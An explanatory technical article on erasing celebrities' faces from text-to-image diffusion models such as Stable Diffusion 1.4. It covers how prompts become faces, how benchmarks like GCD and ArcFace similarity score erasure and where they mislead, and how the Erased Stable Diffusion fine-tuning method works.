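# Erasing celebrities' identities from diffusion models, and the attacks that restore them

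## How an image model turns a name into a face

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that produce pictures from written descriptions. They learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. Many of these images are photographs of famous people captioned with their names, so the models learn to draw those people too. A user can then generate a picture of a real person in a scene that never happened. One response is concept erasure, in which researchers change a trained model so that it stops generating a chosen concept, here a named person's face, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Most studies of erasure, and of the attacks that restore an erased face, use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which the research group CompVis released in 2022.

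The unedited model draws celebrities well. In *MACE*, a paper on erasing many concepts at once, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to generate portraits of 200 celebrities. An automatic face classifier recognised the right person in 96% of the images for one half of the list and 94% for the other. They had chosen names that the model draws recognisably, so these figures describe its best cases. Every erasure method interferes with some step in how the model turns a name into a face, and those steps explain much of what later goes wrong.

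### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. An autoencoder first learns to compress images into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and to expand latents back into images. All generation then happens on latents. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent, which has 48 times fewer numbers.

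Given the prompt "a portrait of Brad Pitt", a text encoder splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start token in front and an end token behind, then repeats the end token until there are 77 tokens. It then computes an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP, a separate model that learned to match images with captions. Rombach and colleagues had trained their text encoder together with the rest of their system, but CompVis used CLIP's already trained encoder and kept it fixed.

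The part that draws is a network known as the U-Net. It learns by repairing damaged latents. In training, a random amount of noise goes into the latent of a real photograph:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise of the same size, $t$ is the timestep, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so that a high $t$ means almost pure noise. The U-Net receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the timestep and the caption, and estimates the noise. The training loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

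$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images, their captions, draws of noise and timesteps, and $c$ is the set of caption embeddings. The term $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net's noise prediction, where $\theta$ represents the U-Net's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The double bars with the raised 2 mean the sum of squared differences.

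This loss has no term specific to people. But when a caption contains "Brad Pitt", the network's error is smaller if removing its estimated noise leaves his features rather than someone else's. Training on many captioned photographs therefore stores the link between his name and face in $\theta$, though not as a separate entry that an engineer could look up and delete.

The caption reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) places at four resolutions of the latent grid, from 64 by 64 down to 8 by 8. Each layer computes

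$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV$$

The queries $Q=W_Q f$ come from the image features $f$ at that layer, one for each position in the picture. The keys $K=W_K c$ and values $V=W_V c$ come from the text, one of each per token. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, $d$ is the length of a query, and $\top$ marks a transposed matrix. The layer compares each position's query with every token's key, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives the weighted average of the values. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a word has its effect, and the values determine what it contributes there. Erasure methods often target $W_K$ and $W_V$ because the prompt enters the U-Net only through these two matrices.

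Attention weights do not directly measure meaning, though. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of 1.4, and found that more than nine tenths of the total went to the start token, which holds no information about the prompt. A name affects the image through the small share that remains.

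To generate a picture, the model starts from a latent of pure noise and removes the noise in steps, 50 of them in the experiments of Lu and colleagues. At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty caption, and the sampler combines them by classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

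Here $\tilde\epsilon$ is the noise estimate that the sampler uses, and $s$ is the guidance scale. The empty caption, $\varnothing$, is an empty string of text (*Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2022). At $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. CompVis' own example uses 7.5, which greatly exaggerates what the prompt adds. The U-Net can predict noise with or without a prompt because CompVis dropped the caption from 10% of examples in the last stage of training.

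Bayes' rule inspired the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). If the network's predictions were perfect, the difference in the brackets would point towards images whose captions are easier to guess. Real networks only approximate this. Guidance makes images match their prompts more closely, but also makes them vary less. For a celebrity prompt, the difference is what the words, including the name, add to the prediction made without a prompt. Erased Stable Diffusion, an early erasure method, trains the model to subtract this difference instead of adding it.

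After the last denoising step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. The decoder does not receive the prompt, so the latent already determines whose face appears.

Newer models such as FLUX replace the U-Net with a stack of transformer blocks. They also use a "rectified flow", in which the noisy image is a mixture $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ of the clean image $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1 (Zheng, 2026, *When Few Steps Are Enough*). The network learns to predict the velocity $x_0-\epsilon$, which points straight from the noise to the image, whereas Stable Diffusion predicts the noise.

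### First a face, then whose face

Yi and colleagues found that the overall shape of an image appears in the first few denoising steps, followed by texture and fine detail. Their explanation is that natural images are strongest in broad, slowly changing patterns, while noise is equally strong in coarse and fine ones. Added noise therefore hides fine detail before it hides broad shapes, and a network that reverses the process recovers the broad shapes first.

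The oval of a face forms before the eyelashes, but this order doesn't explain why a sample becomes one person rather than another. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) develops an explanation using a dataset of just two points, −1 and 1. While the noise is high, denoising pulls every sample towards the midpoint, 0, and chance movements to either side cancel out. Once the surviving share of the signal passes about 0.64 (on a scale from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data), the midpoint becomes unstable. A small push then sends the sample to one side, where it stays. Their experiments with trained image models, including models of celebrity faces, were consistent with this explanation. They could skip the earliest steps with little loss of quality, up to a threshold after which quality fell sharply.

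With more than two outcomes there are several such turning points. Li and Chen (*Critical windows*, 2024) proved that, for certain mixtures of bell-shaped clusters, the process settles differences between distant groups before differences between close ones. If real images behave similarly, the model should settle that the image is a face before it settles whose face it is, because a man's portrait differs far more from a landscape than from another man's portrait. Lu and colleagues give the example of prompts for Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. Both images begin as a vague outline that could become anyone, and the identity emerges after the turning point, so their method concentrates its training on later steps.

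The order has better support than the timing. Yi and colleagues removed the prompt for the last 20 of 50 steps, using 30,000 ordinary captions, and the images barely changed, with a similarity of 0.996 (1 means identical). This suggests that a name has little effect near the end, but the measure compares general content and might hardly change if one face were swapped for a similar one.

Zheng measured identity directly, but in a set-up where FLUX receives the face from a photograph instead of a name. The similarity between the photograph and the output, measured with the face recognition model ArcFace, was 0.505 in 4-step runs, 0.615 in 8-step runs and 0.589 in 28-step runs. A few large steps are therefore enough to produce a likeness, but because every run went from noise to a finished image, the figures don't show when the likeness forms during a long run. *DVI* (2025), a method for generating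 pictures of a given person, is based on the assumption that composition and lighting form early and facial detail late. None of the studies in this group has tracked the effect of a celebrity's name step by step in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### How a name spreads through the prompt

The text encoder computes each token's embedding from that token and all the tokens before it. In "a portrait of Brad Pitt", the embeddings of "a", "portrait" and "of" therefore contain no information about the name. The embeddings of all tokens after a name do contain information about it, including those of ordinary words such as "at a public event" in "Brad Pitt at a public event".

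The name also affects the padding tokens. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that CLIP, unlike many language models, has no mask to keep these tokens empty of meaning. If every word in the portrait prompt is one token, the start token and the five words fill 6 of the 77 places, and the other 71 hold end tokens that all carry information about the name.

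The end tokens strongly affect the image. Yi and colleagues swapped the end tokens in 3,000 pairs of prompts, so that each prompt's words were followed by the other's end tokens. The images mostly matched the prompt that supplied the end tokens. With "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", the object came from that prompt, although a colour from the other prompt's words could remain. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that a single end token is enough to produce a similar image. In work on erasure, Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of the word "puppy" with that of the final end token, and the model still drew a puppy.

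An edit that changes only the model's response to the tokens "Brad" and "Pitt" misses most of the places where the name is present. FLUX has a milder form of this problem. When *Padding Tone* (2025) generated images with FLUX from only the padding tokens of the prompt "two dogs writing poetry", the images kept several visual features of the scene but not the writing of poetry.

### Changing the weights, and who can change them back

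Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on few examples and often with a new loss, so that its weights move away from where they were. A common way to do it cheaply is LoRA, low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns an addition made of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BD$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $D$ is $r \times n$, with $r$ much smaller than $m$ or $n$. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and $r=4$, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of the million in full fine-tuning. Training fewer numbers does little harm because, as Lu and colleagues note, the change a specific task requires usually has few independent directions.

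Knowledge of famous people may also be concentrated in a limited part of the network. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) intervened in the blocks of FLUX that seemed to hold the most knowledge about a subject. The damage was clearly greater for celebrities than for animals, which suggests that the model's knowledge of animals is more spread out.

Developers can filter prompts or check each image before the user sees it, which is simpler than editing the model's weights. Both methods work as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers. But Stable Diffusion has open weights, so anyone can download the files and run them. In CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the safety checker is in a separate folder from the U-Net and the text encoder, and a user can leave it out. The model card lists "impersonating individuals without their consent" as misuse, but it can't prevent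 this when people run the model on their own computers. An edit to the weights is at least included when someone downloads the edited model.

How well such an edit holds depends on what an attacker can access. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the images that come back. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights, and can calculate exactly how a small change to an input would alter the output. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) describe a white-box attacker who also knows the erasure method and has some example pictures of the erased concept and a fair amount of computing power. They don't allow this attacker to alter the weights, because fine-tuning on enough pictures of the person would trivially undo the erasure. A real attacker who has downloaded the model can ignore that restriction.

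The more thorough remedy would be to remove a person's photographs from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. CompVis estimates that training Stable Diffusion version 1 took 150,000 hours on A100 processors, or about 24 days on the 256 it used. A developer would have to repeat that training whenever somebody new asked for removal. By comparison, Lu and colleagues trained the LoRA for each erased concept for 50 update steps, while the last training stage of version 1.4 alone took 225,000 steps.

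Filtering the training data does not guarantee that a model will be unable to produce the removed content, either. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on data from which its developers had tried to remove explicit images, yet Lu and colleagues counted 586 exposed body parts in the images it generated from a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 743 for version 1.4. A filter for one person, rather than for nudity, would have to find every picture of them, including those whose captions omit their name.

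The evidence on erased faces comes from research models. Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Pham and colleagues attacked edited versions of the same model. Other academic groups had released some of those versions, and Pham's team rebuilt others from the groups' code.

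## How to score whether an erased face still appears

Researchers use face recognition software to check whether an erased face still appears, because the most widely used benchmark requires up to 5,000 images per edited model, far too many to judge by eye. Some use a classifier, which picks the most likely name for each face from a fixed list of celebrities. Others use an embedding model, which turns each face into a list of numbers, and measure how close those numbers are to the ones from real photographs of the person. Most studies that erase names use a classifier. Embeddings are more common when the image model receives a photograph instead of a name, since they work for anyone with a few reference pictures, famous or not.

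### Picking a name from a list

The usual classifier is the GIPHY Celebrity Detector (GCD), an open tool that covers about 2,300 famous faces. It looks for a face in the image and then ranks the names on its list. Researchers count how often the top-ranked name (the "top-1" answer) matches the name in the prompt. Acc_e is this rate for the erased identities, and a good edit makes it low. Acc_s is the rate for the retained identities, the people the model should still draw, and it should stay high.

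GCD is a closed-set classifier, so it always outputs a name from its list. If an edited model generates a stranger's face, GCD still labels it as some celebrity, though rarely the erased one. GCD can't score the erasure of anyone not on its list.

Lu and colleagues used GCD, and later papers have too. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used it after erasing one, five and ten people through the text encoder. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used it for 10, 20 and 50 people, and used a different celebrity classifier for its other identity tests.

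### The benchmark of 200 celebrities

Lu and colleagues split the 200 celebrities in their benchmark, whose portraits GCD had identified with more than 99% accuracy, into 100 to erase and 100 to retain. Four tests erase 1, 5, 10 or all 100 of the first group, and each test checks all 100 retained people. The edit redirects each erased name to an anchor, a generic concept that the model should draw instead. The anchor is "a woman" in the one-person test, which erases Melania Trump, and "a person" in the others.

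Many celebrities in the two groups share first names. The list to erase includes Bill Clinton and Amy Adams, and the list to retain includes Bill Murray, Amy Poehler, Amy Schumer and Amy Winehouse. An edit that damages the model's response to "Bill" or "Amy" in general therefore lowers Acc_s.

Each name goes into five prompts, which ask for a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting, an official photo and an image of the person at a public event. Five random starting points per prompt give 25 images per person, or 2,500 for the retained group. The test with 100 erased people adds another 2,500. The smaller tests use only 250 images of erased people in total, so one image changes Acc_e by 0.4 percentage points, and the one-person result depends on one face.

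The benchmark combines the two shares in a harmonic mean:

$$H_c=\frac{2}{(1-\mathrm{Acc}_e)^{-1}+(\mathrm{Acc}_s)^{-1}}$$

After Lu and colleagues erased all 100 people with their full method, Acc_e was 4.31% and Acc_s was 84.56%. This gives

$$H_c=\frac{2}{1/0.9569+1/0.8456}=\frac{2}{1.0450+1.1826}=0.8978$$

or 89.78%. The unedited model had an Acc_e of 96.48% and an Acc_s of 93.88%, so

$$H_c=\frac{2}{1/0.0352+1/0.9388}=\frac{2}{28.409+1.065}=0.0679$$

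or 6.79%. An ordinary average of 3.52% and 93.88% would have given the unedited model 48.7%, although nobody had erased anything. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low.

The combined score doesn't show which part is low. Lu and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of their method. One scored 46.72% because GCD still recognised the erased people in 67.79% of images. Another almost completely removed the erased people, with an Acc_e of 0.08%, but scored only 48.66% because GCD recognised the retained people in just 32.16% of images. Somebody who wants to protect the erased people would much prefer the second version, though somebody who wants a usable image generator might prefer the first.

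H_c also depends on how well GCD recognises people before any edit. For the retained people in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lu and colleagues measured 93.88% accuracy, while Farashah and colleagues measured 89.8% on the same benchmark. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gong and colleagues measured 90.12% for the retained people and 89.84% for the ten people to be erased. Their unedited model scored 18.26% on the same formula, nearly three times the 6.79% above, only because GCD failed to recognise more of the pictures. In the set-up of Lu and colleagues, an edit that removed every erased face and left all others untouched would score 96.8%, not 100%. Comparing H_c across papers is therefore risky without each unedited model's accuracy figures.

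### Low scores without good erasure

Acc_e can fall even if the remaining faces are as recognisable as before because, as Farashah and colleagues point out, an image in which GCD finds no face counts as "not recognised". Suppose a model draws 100 pictures of a celebrity, all with a visible face, and GCD recognises 96. An edit then turns 50 of the pictures into landscapes and leaves the other 50 unchanged. If GCD recognises 48 of the remaining 50, Acc_e falls from 96% to 48%.

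You can see the problem in the face ratio, the share of images with a detectable face, which is 50% in this example. Dividing Acc_e by the face ratio gives the share of those faces that GCD recognises, which is still 96%.

When Farashah and colleagues prompted edited models for the erased people, Erased Stable Diffusion produced a detectable face in only 66.0% to 73.6% of images, depending on how many people they had erased. Part of its low Acc_e therefore comes from pictures without faces. Lu and colleagues saw the same tendency in Erased Stable Diffusion and described the results as often unpredictable. In the same test by Farashah and colleagues, Unified Concept Editing, which changes the attention weights directly, produced a detectable face in more than 98% of images, so its Acc_e reflects changed faces.

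A picture without a face, such as a landscape, protects the person's likeness, but it is still a failure if the edit should produce a generic person, as the benchmark's anchors imply.

Some researchers instead leave out images without faces. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (Tok, 2026) does this in a study of Arc2Face, a model that draws a person from the embedding of a photograph. A model that draws landscapes without disguising anyone then gains no advantage, but one that draws a single face in 100 attempts gets its whole score from that face. The face ratio is therefore needed whether or not faceless images are left out. The ratio also depends on the face detector's settings. At the usual confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector missed so many generated faces that the misses dominated the results, so Tok lowered the threshold to 0.1.

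Top-1 scoring also counts an image as a successful erasure when GCD ranks the erased person second, even if the top two names were nearly tied. A face can strongly resemble the erased person and still be slightly closer to somebody else on the list.

Averages also hide which people remain recognisable. An Acc_e of 4.31% over 100 people could mean that each of them is recognisable in about one image out of 25, or that four people are recognisable in nearly every image and the rest almost never. Tok found a similarly uneven pattern in one of the settings it tested. On average, only 2.64% of faces still matched the person who should have been forgotten, but 28 of the 30 people had no matches at all, so the other two must have averaged about 40%. For those two people, every photograph produced a match in at least one of eight attempts. An attacker needs only one good image, so results for each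 person matter more than the average.

All five benchmark prompts contain the person's full name. For objects, Lu and colleagues also tested synonyms, such as "aircraft" for "airplane", but celebrities have fewer agreed synonyms. A low Acc_e is therefore only weak evidence that a nickname or description won't produce the face, and no evidence that inputs an attacker has searched for won't. Farashah and colleagues found an Acc_e of 5.2% after erasing ten people with a method called GLoCE, but a white-box attack on the same kind of model succeeded on 38% of 50 images.

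### Measuring how close two faces are

ArcFace turns a cropped face into an embedding of 512 numbers. Its training brings pictures of the same person close together and pushes different people apart. To compare a generated face with a real person, researchers usually average the embeddings of several photographs of that person, which gives a central point called a centroid. They then calculate the cosine similarity:

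$$s_y(g)=\frac{\phi(g)\cdot c_y}{\lVert\phi(g)\rVert\,\lVert c_y\rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the generated face, $\phi(g)$ is its embedding, and $c_y$ is the centroid of person $y$. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and the double bars give a vector's length. A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and unrelated faces usually score near 0.

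Identity Score Matching (ISM) uses this similarity as a score. *PIU* (Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) reports it separately for the person erased from Arc2Face and for people meant to be kept. Even before erasure, the score was 0.78, not 1, because no generated picture reproduces the centroid exactly.

They also report a measure called Selective Removal and Keep (SRK), which assigns each face to the person with the nearest centroid and rewards both forgetting and preservation. The two measures can give very different results. Unified Concept Editing reduced the similarity to the erased person from 0.78 to 0.59, but SRK rose only from 0.99 to 1.00, while a successful method scored 88.96. The faces had changed, but probably not enough for anyone else to become the nearest match.

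In the same paper, Cancino Estrada and colleagues increased the erasure strength in four steps. The similarity fell from 0.564 to 0.341, 0.283 and 0.185, while SRK jumped from 1.6 to 82.1 and then levelled off at 90.1 and 90.4. A measure based on the nearest person changes abruptly when a different person becomes the nearest match, and hardly at all before or after. GCD's top-1 answer should behave similarly, because it also reduces each face to a single name.

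One problem with similarity is that it can fall because the model has become worse at drawing everyone. When Cancino Estrada and colleagues removed the part of their training loss that protects other people, similarity to the erased person dropped to 0.048, an excellent score on its own. But the similarity of retained people to their own photographs also dropped to 0.229, compared with 0.734 in the unedited model.

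A low score also means little unless the unedited model scored high. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured how closely faces in generated videos resembled five public figures. Before erasure, one video model scored 0.66 for Barack Obama but only 0.15 for Angela Merkel. After erasure with their method, the scores were 0.07 and −0.02. This is strong evidence that Obama was erased, but much weaker evidence for Merkel, because the model apparently couldn't draw her well even before erasure.

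Xie and colleagues interpret negative scores as a sign that the edit steers the model away from the person's face. But the scores of unrelated people are spread around zero, so −0.02 is also consistent with a picture of a stranger.

### Choosing a threshold and requiring a match

Researchers need a similarity cutoff to decide whether a face counts as the erased person. Tok set one using 23,856 pairs of real photographs of different people, allowing at most 1% of the pairs, or 238, to be false matches. The 238th most similar pair had a similarity of 0.1465, which became the cutoff for all later tests.

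This cutoff is lower than the 0.78 that Cancino Estrada and colleagues measured for an unedited model, so it counts even a moderate likeness as a match. That makes it cautious for erased people, where a match is a failure, but generous for retained people, where a match is a success. The 1% rate applies only to the kind of pairs used to set the cutoff, and pairs of people who look alike will pass it more often.

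Tok therefore added a second condition. A face is a verified match to person $y$ only if $y$ is the most similar person in a reference gallery and the similarity reaches the cutoff $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{match}(g,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is the nearest person and } s_y(g)\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The gallery for each test had seven people: the person to be erased, the three people most similar to them, and three chosen at random. Suppose a generated face scores 0.12 for the erased person and less for everyone else. The erased person is the nearest match, but the score is below the cutoff of 0.1465, so the face is probably a stranger's and doesn't count as a match. Without the cutoff, the face would count as a failed erasure.

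Now suppose a face scores 0.40 for the erased person and 0.55 for a lookalike. The rule again counts no match, because the lookalike scores higher. That is sensible if the picture shows the lookalike, but a score of 0.40 still indicates considerable likeness to the erased person.

The second case occurred in the most successful setting, which redirected each erased person to the least similar of their three lookalikes. Tok counted no verified matches among 710 detected faces. The median similarity to the erased person was still 0.23, so at least half of the faces would have counted as matches if the cutoff were the only test. This doesn't prove that the erasure failed, because an accurate picture of a lookalike would also have some similarity to the erased person. But faces can still noticeably resemble the erased person when the verified-match rate is zero, so a reader needs the similarity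 scores as well.

The studies use the two families of measure as follows.

| Study | What the model receives | Face recognition | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | A name | GCD | Top-1 name |
| Farashah and colleagues | A name | GCD | Top-1 name, with no face counted as not recognised |
| Gong and colleagues | A name | GCD and another celebrity classifier | Predicted name |
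| Xie and colleagues | A name, for video | Face similarity | Similarity, with no cutoff |
| Cancino Estrada and colleagues | A face embedding | ArcFace | Average similarity (ISM) and nearest person (SRK) |
| Tok | A face embedding | ArcFace, then AdaFace | Nearest person above a cutoff |

### Sketches, paintings and human viewers

Generated images can differ from the photographs on which face recognition usually works, especially when the prompt asks for a drawing. The benchmark of 200 celebrities gives some indirect evidence that GCD can still recognise faces in such images. Two of the benchmark's five prompts ask for a sketch or an oil painting, so 40% of the images are in these styles. In the unedited model, GCD missed 3.52% of the images of the people to be erased. Even if every miss was a sketch or a painting, GCD still recognised about 91% of the sketches and paintings of these people.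 The same calculation gives at least 85% for the retained group.

GCD can therefore recognise at least some stylised faces. But it is unusually good at recognising these 200 people, and a model's "sketch" of a celebrity may be close to a photograph, so the figures may be lower for other people and for more abstract styles.

For embeddings, the main check is a second recognition model. This matters particularly for Arc2Face, which takes ArcFace embeddings as its input, so an edit could learn to change what ArcFace measures without changing the face much. Tok scored the same images again with AdaFace, using a separate cutoff. In the least effective setting, 51.9% of faces matched the erased person according to ArcFace and 49.5% according to AdaFace. Across all 120 combinations of person and setting, the two models' results had a correlation of 0.94. The measured erasure is therefore unlikely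 to be specific to ArcFace, although both models could make the same errors.

Agreement between two models, or with the name in the prompt, doesn't show what a human viewer would recognise. ArcFace works on a cropped face, while a viewer also sees hair, clothes and setting. A stranger with a politician's hairstyle at the politician's usual lectern might be mistaken for the politician, even with a similarity score far below the cutoff. A little informal evidence points the other way. Cancino Estrada and colleagues could still see recognisable traits of the original people in their images, which had an average similarity of 0.564.

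Looking at the images can also reveal errors in the software. When Farashah and colleagues tested the erasure of nudity from FLUX, a detector called NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the unedited model's images on one set of prompts, while a second model, LlavaGuard, rated only 11.5% of the same images as unsafe. They inspected images that NudeNet had flagged after erasure and found people wearing clothes. They suggest that the more realistic skin in FLUX's images may trigger NudeNet more easily. This result concerns nudity, not identity, but it is a reason to recheck GCD before using it on a newer image model.

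### CLIP score and FID do not measure identity

Papers on erasure usually report two more numbers. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how much the overall statistics of two sets of images differ, and lower is better. Lu and colleagues calculated both from 30,000 captions of everyday scenes in a dataset called MS-COCO. The results show whether the edit has made the model worse at generating ordinary images, but not whether a particular person's face is gone.

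A high face-quality score can't be used to tell whether an identity was erased, because quality can stay high after the identity changes. When Cancino Estrada and colleagues applied their method, similarity to the erased person fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while the face-quality score fell only from 0.76 to 0.75.

FID is also hard to compare between papers. Lu and colleagues report an FID of 14.04 for the unedited model, whereas Gong and colleagues use the unedited model's images as the reference for scoring each edited model. FID also depends on the number of images. For the same model with nudity erased, Farashah and colleagues report an FID of 13.96 with 5,000 captions and 46.50 with 1,000.

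## Erasure by fine-tuning: Erased Stable Diffusion and its contemporaries

Between March and May 2023, four research groups published methods that fine-tune Stable Diffusion to erase a concept, and later papers often compare new methods with them. The four methods differ mainly in what the model is trained to generate when a prompt contains the erased name.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). To erase a celebrity, ESD needs the person's name but no pictures, because the original model already links the name to a face.

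### From a probability to a training target

ESD starts from a goal for the edited model:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $x$ is an image, $c$ is the name, $\theta^*$ are the original weights and $\theta$ are the edited ones. The sign $\propto$ means "equal apart from a constant factor". $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the image has the name as its caption, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The caption "Brad Pitt" is very probable for a clear picture of him, so the division makes such pictures rarer compared with all others.

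The model can't calculate $P(c\mid x)$ directly, but Bayes' rule turns it into $P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. The next step is to take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image. $P(c)$ and the constant factor disappear, because neither depends on $x$:

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,\bigl[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\bigr]$$

Each gradient points in the direction in which an image becomes more probable. A diffusion model already estimates these gradients. By a statistical result called Tweedie's formula, the noise prediction at a given timestep is the gradient multiplied by a fixed negative number. That number is the same in every term, so it cancels, which leaves the training target:

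$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The brackets contain the same difference as in classifier-free guidance, but with a minus sign in front.

A noise prediction in Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 16,384 numbers. Suppose that one of them is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the name, and that $\eta=1$. The target is

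$$0.2-1\times(0.5-0.2)=-0.1$$

Adding the name raises this number by 0.3 in the original model, but the edited model learns to lower it by 0.3 instead. The sampler then multiplies this change by the guidance scale. With a scale of 7.5, the original model gives $0.2+7.5\times0.3=2.45$. If the prediction without a prompt is still 0.2 after the edit, the edited model gives $0.2+7.5\times(-0.3)=-2.05$.

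With $\eta=3$ the target would be −0.7. A larger $\eta$ erases more but also does more damage. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With $\eta=10$, the figures were 92% and 34%.

The goal covers every image the model might produce, but the training target applies only to prompts that contain the name. Other prompts for the same thing are affected only if the edit spreads to them, and there is some evidence that it partly does. Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", each from a separate copy of the model. When they then asked for the tower by its usual name, it appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and an average of 38 of 100 from the edited copies.

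### The training loop

ESD uses two copies of the U-Net. One is frozen, and training changes the other. Each update has four steps:

1. The trainable copy starts from noise and partly denoises an image for the prompt "Brad Pitt".
2. The frozen copy makes two noise predictions for this unfinished latent, one with the name and one with an empty caption.
3. The formula above combines the two predictions into a target.
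4. The trainable copy makes its own prediction with the name, and the optimiser adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the target.

The loss is a squared error, which *CRCE* (2025), a later paper on erasure, writes in this form:

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2$$

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the update 1,000 times, with one image each time.

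The target has to come from the frozen copy. If it came from the trainable copy, and that copy had already learned to predict −0.1 with the name, the formula would give $0.2-(-0.1-0.2)=0.5$. This is the original prediction, so training would bring the face back.

The unfinished images, however, come from the trainable copy, so they contain less and less of the person as training continues, and later updates will rarely involve latents in which the face is already clear.

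### ESD-x and ESD-u

ESD has two variants. ESD-x changes the U-Net's cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. ESD-u changes the U-Net's other layers, including self-attention, through which parts of the image influence each other. Neither changes the text encoder or the autoencoder.

In similar pictures of cars, Gandikota and colleagues found that cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", whereas self-attention contributed either way. Similarly, in their tests with Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed the style when the prompt named him and left other artists mostly alone, but ESD-u also removed parts of it from other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for styles that a prompt names, and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

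By this reasoning, ESD-x suits a celebrity's name. It weakens the link between the words "Brad Pitt" and his face while leaving the layers that draw faces untouched. But a prompt that doesn't use his name might still produce his face. ESD-u could prevent that, but it is more likely to change how the model draws other people's faces.

In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) saw this trade-off when they used their own method to erase Angelina Jolie. Training all layers of the U-Net slightly changed how Jennifer Aniston looked but barely affected Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan. Training only the cross-attention layers left all three unchanged. Training all layers also changed pictures of Maleficent, a film character played by Jolie, when the prompt didn't mention Jolie, while the cross-attention version carried over less well to such prompts. Heng and Soh judged these effects by eye from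 a few samples, so the results show that the effects can occur but not how often they do.

### Why the picture may contain no person

Heng and Soh also compared ESD-x with their own method on Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, using 1,000 images of each. The original model produced no detectable face in 10.4% of the images for Pitt and 11.7% for Jolie. After erasure with ESD-x, these figures rose to 34.7% and 32.6%. *All but One* (2023) likewise criticises ESD for turning erased concepts into completely unrelated ones.

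The formula explains much of this. ESD subtracts the difference between the predictions with and without the name, which includes everything the name adds to an empty caption. "Brad Pitt" adds his particular features, but also a human being, a man and probably a portrait.

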